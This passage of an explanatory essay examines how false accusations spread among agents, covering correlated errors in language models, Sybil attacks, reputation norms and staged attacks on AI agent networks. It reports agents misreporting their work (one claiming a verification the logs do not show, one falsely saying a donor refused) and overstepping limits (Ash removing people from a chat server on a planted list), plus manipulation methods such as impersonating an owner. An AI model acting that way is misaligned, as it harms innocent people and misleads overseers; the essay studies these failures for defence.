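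In another test, each agent held a clue to a shared problem, and the hub kept repeating a wrong answer. Groups with narrow attention solved 5 to 8% of the problems, whether they had 8, 16 or 24 members, while groups with wide attention solved 63 to 77%.

These results are weaker evidence about language models than they first seem. The test software set the width of attention by leaving low-ranked sources' messages out of each agent's prompt. At the narrowest setting, an agent saw only the hub's message, so it could not weigh the accusation against the other clues. Lack of clues also explains much of the failure in larger games. With sixteen players and narrow attention, the group found the werewolf only 16% of the time without a false accusation, and never after one. In a debate where the agents kept their own answers and no hub dominated, widening attention raised accuracy by only 7 percentage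 points.

### When the origin of a report is lost

An agent can discount a repeated report only if it recognises the repetition. People find this hard. Golub and Jackson cite experiments by Choi, Gale and Kariv in which members of three-person networks updated their beliefs fairly well in simple situations but did worse with repeated observations and with indirect information of uncertain origin.

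Two tests of antivirus scanners in 2009 and 2010 are an unusually clear example. A German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked the Russian company Kaspersky to mark it as malicious and uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many companies' scanners and lists their verdicts. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Kaspersky then repeated the test, according to the company's own account, Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. It created 20 clean files, added false detections for 10 of them and uploaded all 20 over several days. After ten days, other companies had flagged all 10 marked files, and up to 14 companies had flagged the same file.

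Kaspersky's rival ESET pointed out that the figure of 14 was a maximum. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) reports that several companies flagged only one or two of the files, and that one flagged them all, but only as "suspicious" and only in its online scanner. Kaspersky also conceded that some scanners had probably flagged files because of their own overcautious rules rather than by copying. The ten unmarked files could have shown how often that happens, but Kaspersky's account gives no result for them. The test therefore shows that false verdicts spread, but not what share of the later verdicts were copies. Both companies accepted the main point in a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*.

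A company could have a good reason to copy other scanners' verdicts. Many magazines tested scanners on hundreds of thousands of files, too many to check by hand, and classified the unchecked ones partly by what other scanners had found. A scanner could therefore lose marks for correctly passing a clean file that its competitors had flagged. Each copied verdict also made the file look worse to the next company, since VirusTotal listed copied and original verdicts in the same way. Kaspersky admitted that other scanners had sometimes influenced what its own flagged, and Panda Security, another competitor, likewise described the problem as industry-wide.

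In 2015, former employees alleged that Kaspersky had secretly tricked rivals into flagging harmless files. A Reuters story on the allegations, carried by Lincoln Daily News, describes the 2010 test as involving 10 files. Kaspersky denied the allegations and described the test as a single experiment with 20 files, as quoted in *Kaspersky accused of creating fake malware to trip up competitors*. The two numbers are compatible because the company uploaded 20 files and marked 10 of them. The allegations do not change what happened to those files.

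### One accuser under several names

An attacker can produce the same effect on purpose by opening several accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Three accounts that accuse the courier would raise a trusting florist's estimate to 87%. They would also get around the rule that a target is excluded only after two flags, which spares most innocent targets when the observers are separate. Separate agents who agree on a story beforehand can do the same.

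Even a small risk of this kind of attack should make an agent treat unanimous accusations as weaker evidence. Suppose the florist hears from three accounts, and there is a 1% chance that one attacker runs all three and accuses the target whatever it did. Otherwise the accounts belong to separate observers, each as reliable as the baker. Three accusations then have a likelihood ratio of about 12 instead of 125, and the chance that the courier is bad is 39%. With the same 1% risk, ten accusations from ten accounts have a ratio of only 1.1. Each honest observer flags a bad target half the time, so all ten would do so only about once in a thousand cases, and an attack is a much more likely explanation.

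### Separate agents that make the same mistake

Agents can also make the same mistake without communicating. Three customers may each inspect a photograph of the doorstep and conclude that the courier stole the parcel, because they all run on the same language model and it misreads the photograph. A provenance record would correctly show three first-hand reports, so it would not reveal the shared error.

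This problem is known as *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts two studies. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that decision-makers who share a scoring rule can do worse overall than those who judge independently, even if the independent judgments are noisier. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues measured how often systems with shared components reject the same people.

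Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. The researchers also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, even though the employers shared no information about applicants. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the figure is not a rate of wrongful exclusion.

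Another version of the effective number covers agents with equal say whose errors are correlated. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their combined evidence is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. However large *n* becomes, this cannot exceed 1/*r*.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If the models had erred independently, their unanimous answers should have been right 99.99% of the time, but they were right 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

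Newer models are more accurate, but their mistakes can be even more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to check product data, and their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

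| Judges | Correlation of errors | Worth about |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 independent judges |
| Five open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The pattern extends beyond judging text to forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although the models had probably seen some of the answers in training.

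Suppose two agents judging the courier are each as reliable as the baker, and their errors have the 0.56 correlation found for the three leading models. Both would flag an innocent courier 6% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The chance that the courier is bad would be 21% after one flag and only 25% after two, but an agent that assumed independence would put it at 57% after two.

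In tests by Hossain and colleagues, changing the prompt or retraining the same model did little to make the judges' errors more independent. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones helped more, raising the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But more independence did not always produce a better verdict. The three leading models alone reached the right majority decision 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group of eleven, because the weaker models also made more mistakes.

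Researchers dispute how much of this agreement comes from similarity between models. Two models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data of the kind used by Kim and colleagues and adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But they also show that, under their method, questions look hard if all the models share a blind spot. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation vanished, and it came back as they added models from other companies. Kohli avoided this problem by measuring difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges on the main set of questions.

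Agents may make the same mistake because their model has a quirk or because the case is hard. The difference matters when choosing which agents to consult, since a different model can correct a shared quirk but may not help with a hard case. It matters less when deciding how far to trust agreement among the agents already consulted. If a missing parcel is safe at a neighbour's house, the empty doorstep would mislead most observers, so their agreement would be weak evidence against the courier even if they ran on different models.

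## Can one misjudgement spread to those who deal with the accused?

So far, agents have judged the courier by what he did or by what others decided about him. They may also judge each other by how they treat him. If the printer keeps helping the courier after the parcel goes missing, the baker may take the printer for an accomplice. If the baker refuses to help the courier, traders who trust the courier may think the baker is selfish. One mistake about the courier can then harm traders who had nothing to do with the parcel.

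Biologists and economists study this question in models of *indirect reciprocity*, in which agents help those with a good reputation, and each agent's own reputation depends on how it treats others. The findings below concern simulated agents that follow fixed rules, not people or language models.

### How observers judge a helper

Most of these models use the same donation game as Zhu and colleagues, in which a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. Each round pairs a donor and a recipient at random while other agents watch. Each agent follows a norm with two parts. The *assessment rule* determines how an observer judges the donor afterwards, and the *action rule* determines whom an agent helps when it is the donor.

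Under the simplest assessment rule, image scoring, helping is good and refusing is bad, whoever the recipient is. A florist who turns away the cheating roofer then looks as bad as the roofer, so agents have a reason to keep helping cheats. More complex rules avoid this by also taking into account the recipient's reputation, and sometimes the donor's earlier reputation. An assessment rule that uses both reputations covers eight situations, because the donor may be good or bad, the recipient may be good or bad, and the donor may help or refuse. An action rule, which determines whether the donor helps, covers the four combinations of reputations. Each of these twelve cases has two possible answers, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible norms.

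Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all of these and found eight that sustain cooperation and resist cheats if everyone always agrees on everyone's reputation. Researchers call them the *leading eight* and number them L1 to L8. Under all eight, helping a good agent makes the donor good, refusing a good agent makes the donor bad, and a good agent can refuse a bad one and stay good. They differ in how observers judge help given to a bad agent, and in what a bad agent must do to become good again.

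Stern judging, or L6, is the easiest to write out because the donor's earlier reputation doesn't matter.

| Recipient, in the observer's eyes | If the donor helps | If the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Donor becomes good | Donor becomes bad |
| Bad | Donor becomes bad | Donor becomes good |

The action rule is to help good agents and refuse bad ones. Under the bottom row, traders can turn the roofer away without looking selfish, but anyone who helps a bad agent gets a bad reputation too, so bad reputations can spread. This does little harm as long as everyone agrees on who is bad.

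### One error among four traders

Suppose the courier, the baker, the printer and the florist all use stern judging and see every act correctly. They all think well of each other, except that the baker wrongly thinks the courier is bad.

First, the printer lends the courier a cart. The florist sees this as helping a good agent, but the baker sees it as helping a bad one and decides that the printer is bad too. Next, the florist helps the printer, and the baker condemns the florist for the same reason, although the florist has had no dealings with the courier. Then the baker refuses to help the courier. The baker thinks this was right, but the other three see it as refusing a good agent and decide that the baker is bad.

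| Latest event | Agents the baker thinks are bad | What the others think of the baker | Chance that all four will think well of each other again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baker misjudges the courier | Courier | Good | 75% |
| The printer helps the courier | Courier, printer | Good | 50% |
| The florist helps the printer | Courier, printer, florist | Good | 25% |
| The baker refuses the courier | Courier, printer, florist | Bad | 0% |

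The last column follows from formulas that Schmid (2021) derives in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* for random pairings with no further errors. The chance ends at zero because every later act confirms each side's belief that the other is bad. When the three traders help each other, the baker sees them helping agents it considers bad. When they refuse the baker, it sees them refusing an agent it considers good, itself. When the baker refuses them, they see it refusing agents they consider good.

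The baker ends up alone, while the courier loses only one partner. The others are treating the baker's honest mistake as selfishness, though this is not quite wrongful exclusion, because the baker did refuse the courier.

The courier would fare much worse if the baker had first convinced most of the network with a report. Suppose nine of the twelve traders believe it, while the mason and the joiner know that the courier is innocent. Under stern judging, if the mason helps the courier, the nine will condemn the mason for helping someone they believe is bad. If the joiner then helps the mason, they will condemn the joiner too. The agents with the best evidence of the courier's innocence therefore lose their own reputations by acting on it.

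### Which norms recover from a single disagreement

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested the leading eight without assuming that everyone agrees. One part of their analysis, which Schmid's thesis gives in full, starts like the example above. Everyone uses the same norm and thinks well of everyone, except that one agent thinks one other agent is bad. No further errors occur. The results below are for a population of *N* agents.

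| Norm | Chance of full recovery | Growth of recovery time with population size |
|---|---|---|
| L1, L3 (simple standing) | Certain | In proportion to *N* |
| L4, L7 (staying) | Almost certain | In proportion to *N* |
| L2 (consistent standing), L5 | Certain | In proportion to *N* log *N* |
| L6 (stern judging), L8 (judging) | 1 − 1/*N* | In proportion to *N* log *N* |

Under stern judging, one error in a network of twelve has a one in twelve chance of cutting off the agent that made it. Under L4 and L7, the chance is at most about one in twenty million. In a population of a thousand, recovery takes about 6,500 rounds under stern judging but about 1,000 under L1 or L3.

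The four faster norms all let a good agent help a bad one without losing its good reputation. When the printer helps the courier, the baker still thinks well of the printer, so the mistake does not spread through the courier's partners. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* also identifies this judgement of helpers as the key to how quickly the norms recover. The courier can also clear himself by helping anyone, which takes about *N* rounds because he has to wait for his turn as donor.

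Under the other four norms, a good agent that helps a bad one becomes bad. Anyone who meets the courier then loses a good reputation with somebody. If the printer helps him, the baker condemns the printer, and if the baker refuses him, everyone else condemns the baker. Under L2 and L5 the group still always recovers, because a bad agent becomes good by helping another bad agent. Even if the baker has condemned everybody, the next time one of them helps another, the baker will think well of the helper again. Under L6 and L8, a bad agent can't become good this way.

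Recovery under all eight norms depends on the accused having further chances to act in front of those who distrust him. In the donation game, an agent that nobody helps still takes its turn as donor while the others watch. A courier who needs customers before he can show his honesty may get no such chance, as in the hot stove effect that Denrell and March described. These recovery times therefore underestimate how long recovery would take in markets where an excluded agent cannot act.

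### When errors keep happening

Agents rarely have time to settle one disagreement before the next one starts. Hilbe and colleagues therefore also simulated populations of 90 agents, in which 30 used one of the leading eight norms, 30 helped everybody and 30 helped nobody. Each agent had a 90% chance of seeing an act, and 5% of observations were wrong. The table gives the average opinions among the 30 agents that used the norm.

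| Norm | Unconditional helpers judged bad | Unconditional refusers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3% | 8% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | 37% | 10% |
| L3 (simple standing) | 4% | 31% |
| L4 | 5% | 31% |
| L5 | 30% | 42% |
| L6 (stern judging) | 50% | 50% |
| L7 (staying) | 5% | 5% |
| L8 (judging) | 100% | 0% |

The middle column shows how far a bad reputation can spread to agents that never refuse anyone. Under four norms, observers consider these helpers bad 30 to 100% of the time. These are the same four norms under which helping a bad agent harms a good agent's reputation. Part of this effect is deliberate, since unconditional helpers also help cheats. But under stern judging, reputations carry no information, because observers think well of cheats, helpers and their own kind equally often. Under L8, observers eventually think everyone is bad, including each other.

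Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, reach the same conclusion about stern judging by mathematical analysis. In a large population, if observers make any errors at all, they eventually think well of any given agent only half the time. The network as a whole then excludes no agent, but about half of it shuns each one at any moment.

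Without errors, stern judging instead divides the network into two camps. Oishi, Shimada and Ito (2012) proved this in *Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity* for agents that start with random opinions of each other. Two observers who agree about a recipient will also agree about whoever helps or refuses it, while two who disagree will draw opposite conclusions. Agreement and disagreement therefore spread until each agent helps everyone in its own camp and nobody in the other. Oishi and colleagues examined all sixteen assessment rules that depend only on the donor's act and the recipient's reputation, and only stern judging produced this split.

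The split also protects cheats, because a cheat that refuses a member of one camp looks good to the other. If each agent starts out trusting any other with probability *p*, the camps have shares of *p* and 1 − *p*. Agents that help only their own camp can resist cheats if *b*/*c* is greater than

½ × [1/(2*p* − 1)² + 1]

The benefit of help has to be at least 1.3 times what the helper gives up when the split is 90 to 10, but 13 times when it is 60 to 40. In the more even split, a cheat can count on a large camp's approval.

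Misjudgements also affect which norms survive. Hilbe and colleagues let agents copy the norms of more successful agents, with the benefit of receiving help set at five times the cost of giving it. Each of the leading eight in turn competed against unconditional helping and unconditional refusal, again with 5% errors. L3 to L6 each made up less than 1% of the population on average. L8 made up half, but nobody helped anybody. L1 and L7 reached 30% and 24%. Only L2 did well, at 89%, but the population's cooperation rate still rarely exceeded 65% because agents using L2 take so long to settle their disagreements.

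Fujimoto and Ohtsuki are more optimistic about simple standing, or L3. With a 10% error rate and a benefit three times the cost, they found that no small group using another norm of the same type could displace it. This is compatible with Hilbe and colleagues' result because Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested only whether simple standing can survive once nearly everyone uses it. Hilbe and colleagues also tested whether it can return after cheats have taken over. They found that it cannot, because its users consider a cheat good for refusing to help another cheat.

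### Graded scores and forgiveness

The baker's mistake spreads because a single observation turns the courier from good to bad. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) replaced the two labels with a score from −5 to 5. An observer adds a point for each act it approves of, subtracts one for each act it disapproves of, and treats an agent as good if its score is at least zero. If the courier has a score of 5, a mistaken observation lowers it to 4. The baker still helps him and still approves of those who do, so nobody else is affected. The baker would refuse him only after six such mistakes with no approved acts in between.

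In their simulations, recovery time grew in proportion to *N* under all eight norms, and even the slowest norm took only about 1.3 rounds per agent. In their introduction, they also say that four norms keep cooperation well above 75% when 10% of observations are wrong, but their detailed results support this for only three. Cooperation stayed above 80% with L1, L2 and L7, but was only about 50 to 60% with L8.

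Even with graded scores, stern judging produced no lasting cooperation in competition with cheats. One weakness it shares with L3, L4 and L5 is that a bad agent gains approval by refusing another bad agent. A cheat refuses everybody, so it earns points whenever it meets another cheat.

The tolerance that protects the courier also protects the roofer. A cheat that starts with a score of 5 can refuse five good agents in front of the same observer and still count as good. An innocent agent whose score has fallen to −5 needs five approved acts to recover. Schmid and colleagues found that a moderate number of levels worked best, but that even a small change can backfire. Giving L2 three levels instead of two cut its average share of the population from 89% to 46%.

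Occasional forgiveness may seem like a simpler remedy. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, tested two versions with good and bad labels. In one, observers sometimes judged an agent good when the norm required a bad label. In the other, donors sometimes helped an agent when the norm required them to refuse.

Forgiving in private made things worse. If the florist privately forgives the roofer and the printer then refuses the roofer, the florist will condemn the printer for refusing a good agent. In a mixed population with 5% errors, agents using L1 thought badly of each other 11.6% of the time without forgiveness and 12.5% of the time when they forgave 5% of bad acts. Forgiveness also raised how often they thought well of cheats from 7.5% to 13.9% of the time. Even without errors, private forgiveness made these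 agents think badly of each other 4.1% of the time. Over the long run, the average share of cheats in the population rose from 66% to 79%.

Helping an agent despite a bad opinion of it did less harm, because everyone can see the act and judge it in the same way. Agents using L1 had slightly fewer bad opinions of each other (10.9%, down from 11.6%), but they also helped cheats more, and the share of cheats rose slightly. Only L7 benefited overall. Its cooperation was highest when donors helped in about 8% of the cases where they would normally refuse. At that rate, L7's share of the population rose from 24 to 27%, but cheats still dominated.

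### Turning private opinions into a public one

The agents could also share their judgements so that they always agree on who is good. This prevents the division into camps, but the shared opinion may be wrong. The original models of the leading eight kept everyone in agreement by having one observer judge each act for the whole population. If that observer is wrong 5% of the time, so is everyone else. If eleven traders instead watch the act and adopt the majority's view, the group is wrong only when at least six of them are. If each trader errs independently 5% of the time, this happens about once in 170,000 cases. Shared errors would make it much more common, for the reasons given in the previous section.

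Mun, Le and Baek (2024), in *Making public reputation out of private assessments*, studied pooling by repeated averaging. Their agents hold opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and help others in proportion to those opinions. As in DeGroot's model, each agent's weights on the opinions it hears add up to 1. But the weights that all agents place on any one agent's opinion also add up to 1, so nobody gains extra influence. If the baker rates the courier at 0 and the other eleven traders, including the courier, rate him at 1, everyone eventually rates him at 11/12, or about 92%, so the baker's error shrinks but spreads to everyone.

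Averaging opinions quickly removes the differences between them, but it does not correct an error in the average. Whether that error fades depends on how the agents judge later acts. Mun and colleagues found that cooperation withstands small errors only under the four norms that let a good agent help a bad one (L1, L3, L4 and L7). Under the other four, average opinions settle well below full trust, at about 65% for L2, 62% for L5, 50% for stern judging and zero for L8.

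This list overlaps only partly with the norms that did best with graded scores, which were L1, L2 and L7. Mun and colleagues measured whether a population recovers from its own errors, while Schmid and colleagues measured whether a norm can also keep out cheats. Only L1 and L7 passed both tests. Under both norms, a good agent can help a bad one without harming its own reputation, and a bad agent cannot redeem itself by refusing to help another bad agent.

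These errors are all honest mistakes. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* treats deliberate deception as a separate problem, and notes that earlier work had shown only that enough rounds of gossip can overcome accidental errors. The majority vote described above would give little protection against traders who agree on a false story.

### A cooperative group can still exclude the innocent

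Nearly all of these studies measure success by overall cooperation, which barely changes when one innocent agent is excluded. Suppose a hundred agents always help each other, and each act of help gives the recipient 5 and takes 1 from the donor. Each agent then gains 4 on average over two rounds, one as donor and one as recipient. Suppose the other ninety-nine then wrongly refuse to help the courier, while he keeps helping them.

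| | Before the exclusion | After the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests for help that succeed | 100% | 99% |
| Average gain of the other 99 agents | 4.00 | 4.01 |
| The courier's gain | 4.00 | −1.00 |

The others even gain slightly, because they still receive his help without helping him. They would have no reason to suspect a mistake from their own results.

In Giardini and Vilone's model, listeners sometimes mishear gossip, but cooperation can survive many such mistakes. The model has 200 agents in overlapping groups. Half the places in each group are permanent, and the members fill the rest with outsiders whose average reputation among the members is not negative. After each round of play, agents exchange reputation scores in pairs, and the listener averages the score it hears with its own.

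Overall cooperation does not necessarily fall when a group mistakes a cooperator for a cheat and turns it away, because the group can usually find another cooperator and still keeps the cheats out. The opposite mistake does more damage, because it lets a cheat into several groups at once, where the cheat profits at the expense of everyone who contributes.

But the model may understate the harm of wrongful exclusion, because it resets all reputations to zero in each new generation, so a false accusation never follows anyone for long. In a network with permanent records, the same agent could be excluded repeatedly while cooperation in the group stayed high.

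Average reputation can be equally misleading. *We both think you did wrong* (Krellner and Han, 2023) compares populations in which 60% of all opinions are good. In one, 60% of the others approve of each agent, and two random observers agree about a third agent only 52% of the time. In another, everyone approves of the same 60% of agents and nobody approves of the rest, so observers always agree. An agent in the first population can always find a partner, while 40% of agents in the second have none. To detect wrongful exclusion, researchers therefore need to look at how opinions are distributed over individual agents and at what those agents did.

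## Have networks of AI agents turned on an innocent party?

In part, they have. Agents built on language models have joined in accusing an agent that had done nothing wrong, and one agent has removed people from a chat server over invented offences. But none of the cases below shows nearly all the agents in a network refusing to deal with someone because of a false report, as the traders do with the courier. Researchers staged most of these cases, so they knew the accusation was false, but they also chose who would make it and sometimes who would support it.

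### A pile-on among a hundred agents

In April 2026, Microsoft Research described a series of staged attacks on its internal platform. The platform had more than 100 active agents, each acting for a human owner and running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer activated each agent every few minutes. By the time of the tests, the agents had built up weeks of conversations and a reputation score. A low score restricts an agent's access to some tools.

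In one test, the attacker tried to ruin an agent's reputation without appearing in public. The attacker manipulated a trusted agent into posting an invented claim that the target was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote the post and add made-up support. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that posted the claim wrote 108 of them, and the other 41 averaged between four and five each. Some agents invented details, for example that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

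The accusation clearly spread, but it is harder to tell how many agents believed it. Microsoft Research reports that as the thread grew, more agents treated the claim as credible. But a public comment shows only what an agent was willing to write, and the study doesn't include any private questioning of the commenters. It also doesn't give the number of agents the attacker nudged or compare the thread with one where the attacker nudged nobody, so the 42 commenters are not a measure of how many agents would join in on their own. More than half of the agents on the platform did not comment, perhaps because they doubted the claim or never saw it.

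Microsoft Research does not report any exclusion, and its account does not mention a fall in the target's score, a loss of tools or refusals to trade. The votes it describes went to the accusing post and to the agent that objected. If those votes counted towards reputation scores, the accuser gained standing and the objector came closer to losing access than its comment alone would suggest. Agents that noticed this would have had a reason not to voice their doubts, as in the reputational cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe.

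None of the 299 comments was based on a real observation of misconduct, so a reader who mistook the commenters for separate witnesses would have been badly misled.

A record of who posted what would have pointed to the agent that made the first post, not to the attacker. That agent's owner had neither written nor approved the post. In another test on the platform, an attacker asked one agent to collect information from a second. The first agent turned the short instruction into a friendly questionnaire, and the second agent saw no sign of the attacker. Investigators would therefore need a record of private messages as well as public ones to find the source of a planted rumour.

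### When the accuser supplies the witnesses

An agent that doubts an accusation may ask someone else to confirm it. Microsoft Research tested this kind of caution with three accounts that belonged to one attacker. The accounts contacted agents about an invented audit, and each named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it, so an agent that followed up with them was still dealing with the attacker.

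Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds, then listed five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarized each conversation. Another reported that it had already completed the verification, although the system's logs showed no such verification. Other agents refused to treat the accounts' agreement as proof.

The attacker wanted private information and accused nobody, so this test shows only that staged agreement can persuade some agents to act. But the same method could support a false accusation. Microsoft Research gives no success rate for the attack.

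Warnings also spread on the platform without any attacker's help. One agent, which had only a general instruction to protect its owner's data, began to post about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the top posts. Other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and some new agents adopted the same habits before facing an attack. These warnings described kinds of request without naming a culprit. If such a warning is mistaken, agents will turn down some harmless requests, but the refusals will affect many senders rather than one.

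### Would the proposed safeguards have stopped the pile-on?

Microsoft Research proposes safeguards at several levels but does not test them:

- Platforms would watch for unusual patterns, record which agent told what to whom, and trace messages across agents. They would limit how often agents post and how many times a message can be passed on, slow down posts that spread fast, and quarantine suspected outbreaks. They would also make it harder to run several accounts as one attacker, and check whether sources are independent.
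- Agents would require a stated reason before acting and would not believe a claim just because several others repeat it.
- Developers would train models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted and to stay sceptical of repeated claims.
- People would have a reliable way to intervene.

Some of these measures would have done little against the pile-on. The commenters gave reasons, but made them up. A limit on how many times a message can be passed on would not have mattered much, because the accusation was a public post that everyone could read. The platform already enforced a 30-minute delay between posts. If that delay had covered comments, the accuser's 108 comments would have taken more than two days, so either the rule did not cover comments or the pile-on continued despite it.

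A check for multiple accounts would also have missed the problem, since the 42 commenters were different agents with different owners. Asking each agent what it had observed and comparing the answers with the platform's logs would have been more useful, because it would have shown that the invented details had no support.

### False accusations against people

The accusations in *Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, were about people. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts, long-term memory and access to a chat server. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, and the other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

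In the eleventh case, after those two weeks, a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash. The researcher told Ash that a man named Haman Harasha was trying to harm the owner and all Jews, and asked it to tell as many others as possible. The man was probably fictitious, since his name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther. Ash sent the accusation to its full mailing list and beyond. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension prevented it. Within minutes, several recipients contacted the researcher about the message.

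This accusation spread, which is the first stage. According to a diagram in the paper, the man's reputation suffered among agents and the public, but the documented evidence is Ash's message and the recipients' questions and complaints about spam. The paper describes no other agent that repeated the accusation or refused to deal with the man. It is unclear whether even Ash believed the accusation, because it was obeying someone it took for its owner. In another case, an agent refused to broadcast a fake system alert for a researcher who was not its owner. The alert contained hidden instructions, which gave the agent another reason to refuse. Still, the requester's apparent authority may well have influenced Ash more than the plausibility of the accusation did.

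Two agents, Doug and Mira, rejected a false accusation that would have turned them against their own owner. A researcher posing as the owner emailed them to warn that an impostor now controlled the owner's chat and email accounts. Both agents dismissed the email as a trick and asked the owner's chat account for confirmation. The owner replied, "I am still me, your creator", and they accepted this.

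Doug and Mira reached the correct verdict, but an impostor in control of the account would have given them the same answer. They then took each other's agreement as further support, although both relied on the same check. They also rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered. If the warning had been true, they would have failed to catch the impostor and gone on obeying them.

In the sixteenth case, the two agents warned each other about someone who really was testing them. A researcher had separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner later reminded them to check their email, they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was "running the same pattern on both of us". Mira asked their owner for guidance and decided to refuse any further file system requests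 from the researcher.

The paper presents this as a useful form of cooperation, and the warning was accurate. Both agents also had first-hand experience of the requests. But Mira learned little new about what the researcher had done and mainly adopted Doug's interpretation. It could have adopted a mistaken interpretation of an innocent colleague's requests in the same way. The harm would have been limited, since Mira refused one kind of request and did not cut off all contact.

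The only actual exclusion in these cases needed no discussion among agents, because a single agent believed a false record and had the power to shut people out for everyone. The agent, Ash, followed a set of rules in a document that someone other than its owner could edit. A researcher added a list of banned members with alleged reasons, such as violence or privacy violations, and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash used its administrative control of a chat server to remove the people on the list, including some of the researchers. Ash had also sent another agent a link to the document without being asked, which gave false entries a way to spread.

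These cases show what can happen, but not how often. The researchers did not record all their failed attempts, and several of them had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The controlled experiments in the next section are a better way to measure how readily agents follow each other.

### An experiment in which slander mostly failed

Zhu and colleagues obtained a more reassuring result with ALIGN, a system that uses the donation game described at the start. In its standard version, nine agents play 36 rounds, enough for every pair to meet exactly once. Helping costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient 5. The recipient then posts one message about the donor in a permanent public log, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Before each decision, an agent sees this log and its own past dealings.

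Zhu and colleagues ran the test in which two colluding attackers slandered all the ordinary agents with eight models: o4-mini, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with and without its reasoning mode. With most of these models, the ordinary agents earned more on average than the attackers, but Zhu and colleagues do not name the exceptions in their discussion.

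Average earnings can hide a wrongful exclusion, just as cooperation rates can. Suppose seven ordinary agents and two attackers play the standard game, and nobody helps the attackers. If the ordinary agents always help each other, they earn an average of 12 each over the whole game, while the attackers earn nothing. Now suppose six of the ordinary agents believe a false accusation against the seventh and never help it, although it keeps helping them.

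| | No false accusation believed | One innocent agent excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings of all seven ordinary agents | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Average earnings of the six that are not excluded | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| Earnings of the falsely accused agent | 12.0 | −3.0 |
| Earnings of each attacker | 0 | 0 |

Even if one ordinary agent lost everything, the ordinary agents as a group would still do far better than the attackers. The experiment therefore shows that slander usually failed to make cheating worthwhile, but not how often agents refused to help someone because of a false accusation.

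Agents sometimes made false accusations even without an attacker. In one round that Zhu and colleagues show, an agent called Jack paid to help another called Kate. Kate, which ran on Qwen3-235B, then announced that Jack had refused and advised future agents not to help Jack. The paper does not report what happened to Jack afterwards.

Such messages were rare. When a donor helped in the donation game without attackers, reasoning models responded with praise 99.4% of the time, and the other models, which the paper calls chat models, 97.6%. When a donor refused, reasoning models criticized the donor harshly 74.5% of the time, whereas chat models usually stayed neutral.

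Because false criticism is rare, each instance is also more dangerous. Reasoning models criticised at most 0.6% of helpful donors, so harsh criticism from one of them has a likelihood ratio of at least 74.5/0.6, or about 124. An agent that began with odds of 19 to 1 in a donor's favour should raise its estimate of the chance that the donor had refused to 87%. If two of the eight possible witnesses are attackers that criticise everyone but each other, the ratio drops to about 3 and the chance to 14%. An agent that did not know about the attackers would still estimate 87%, so it would have good reason to believe their lies.

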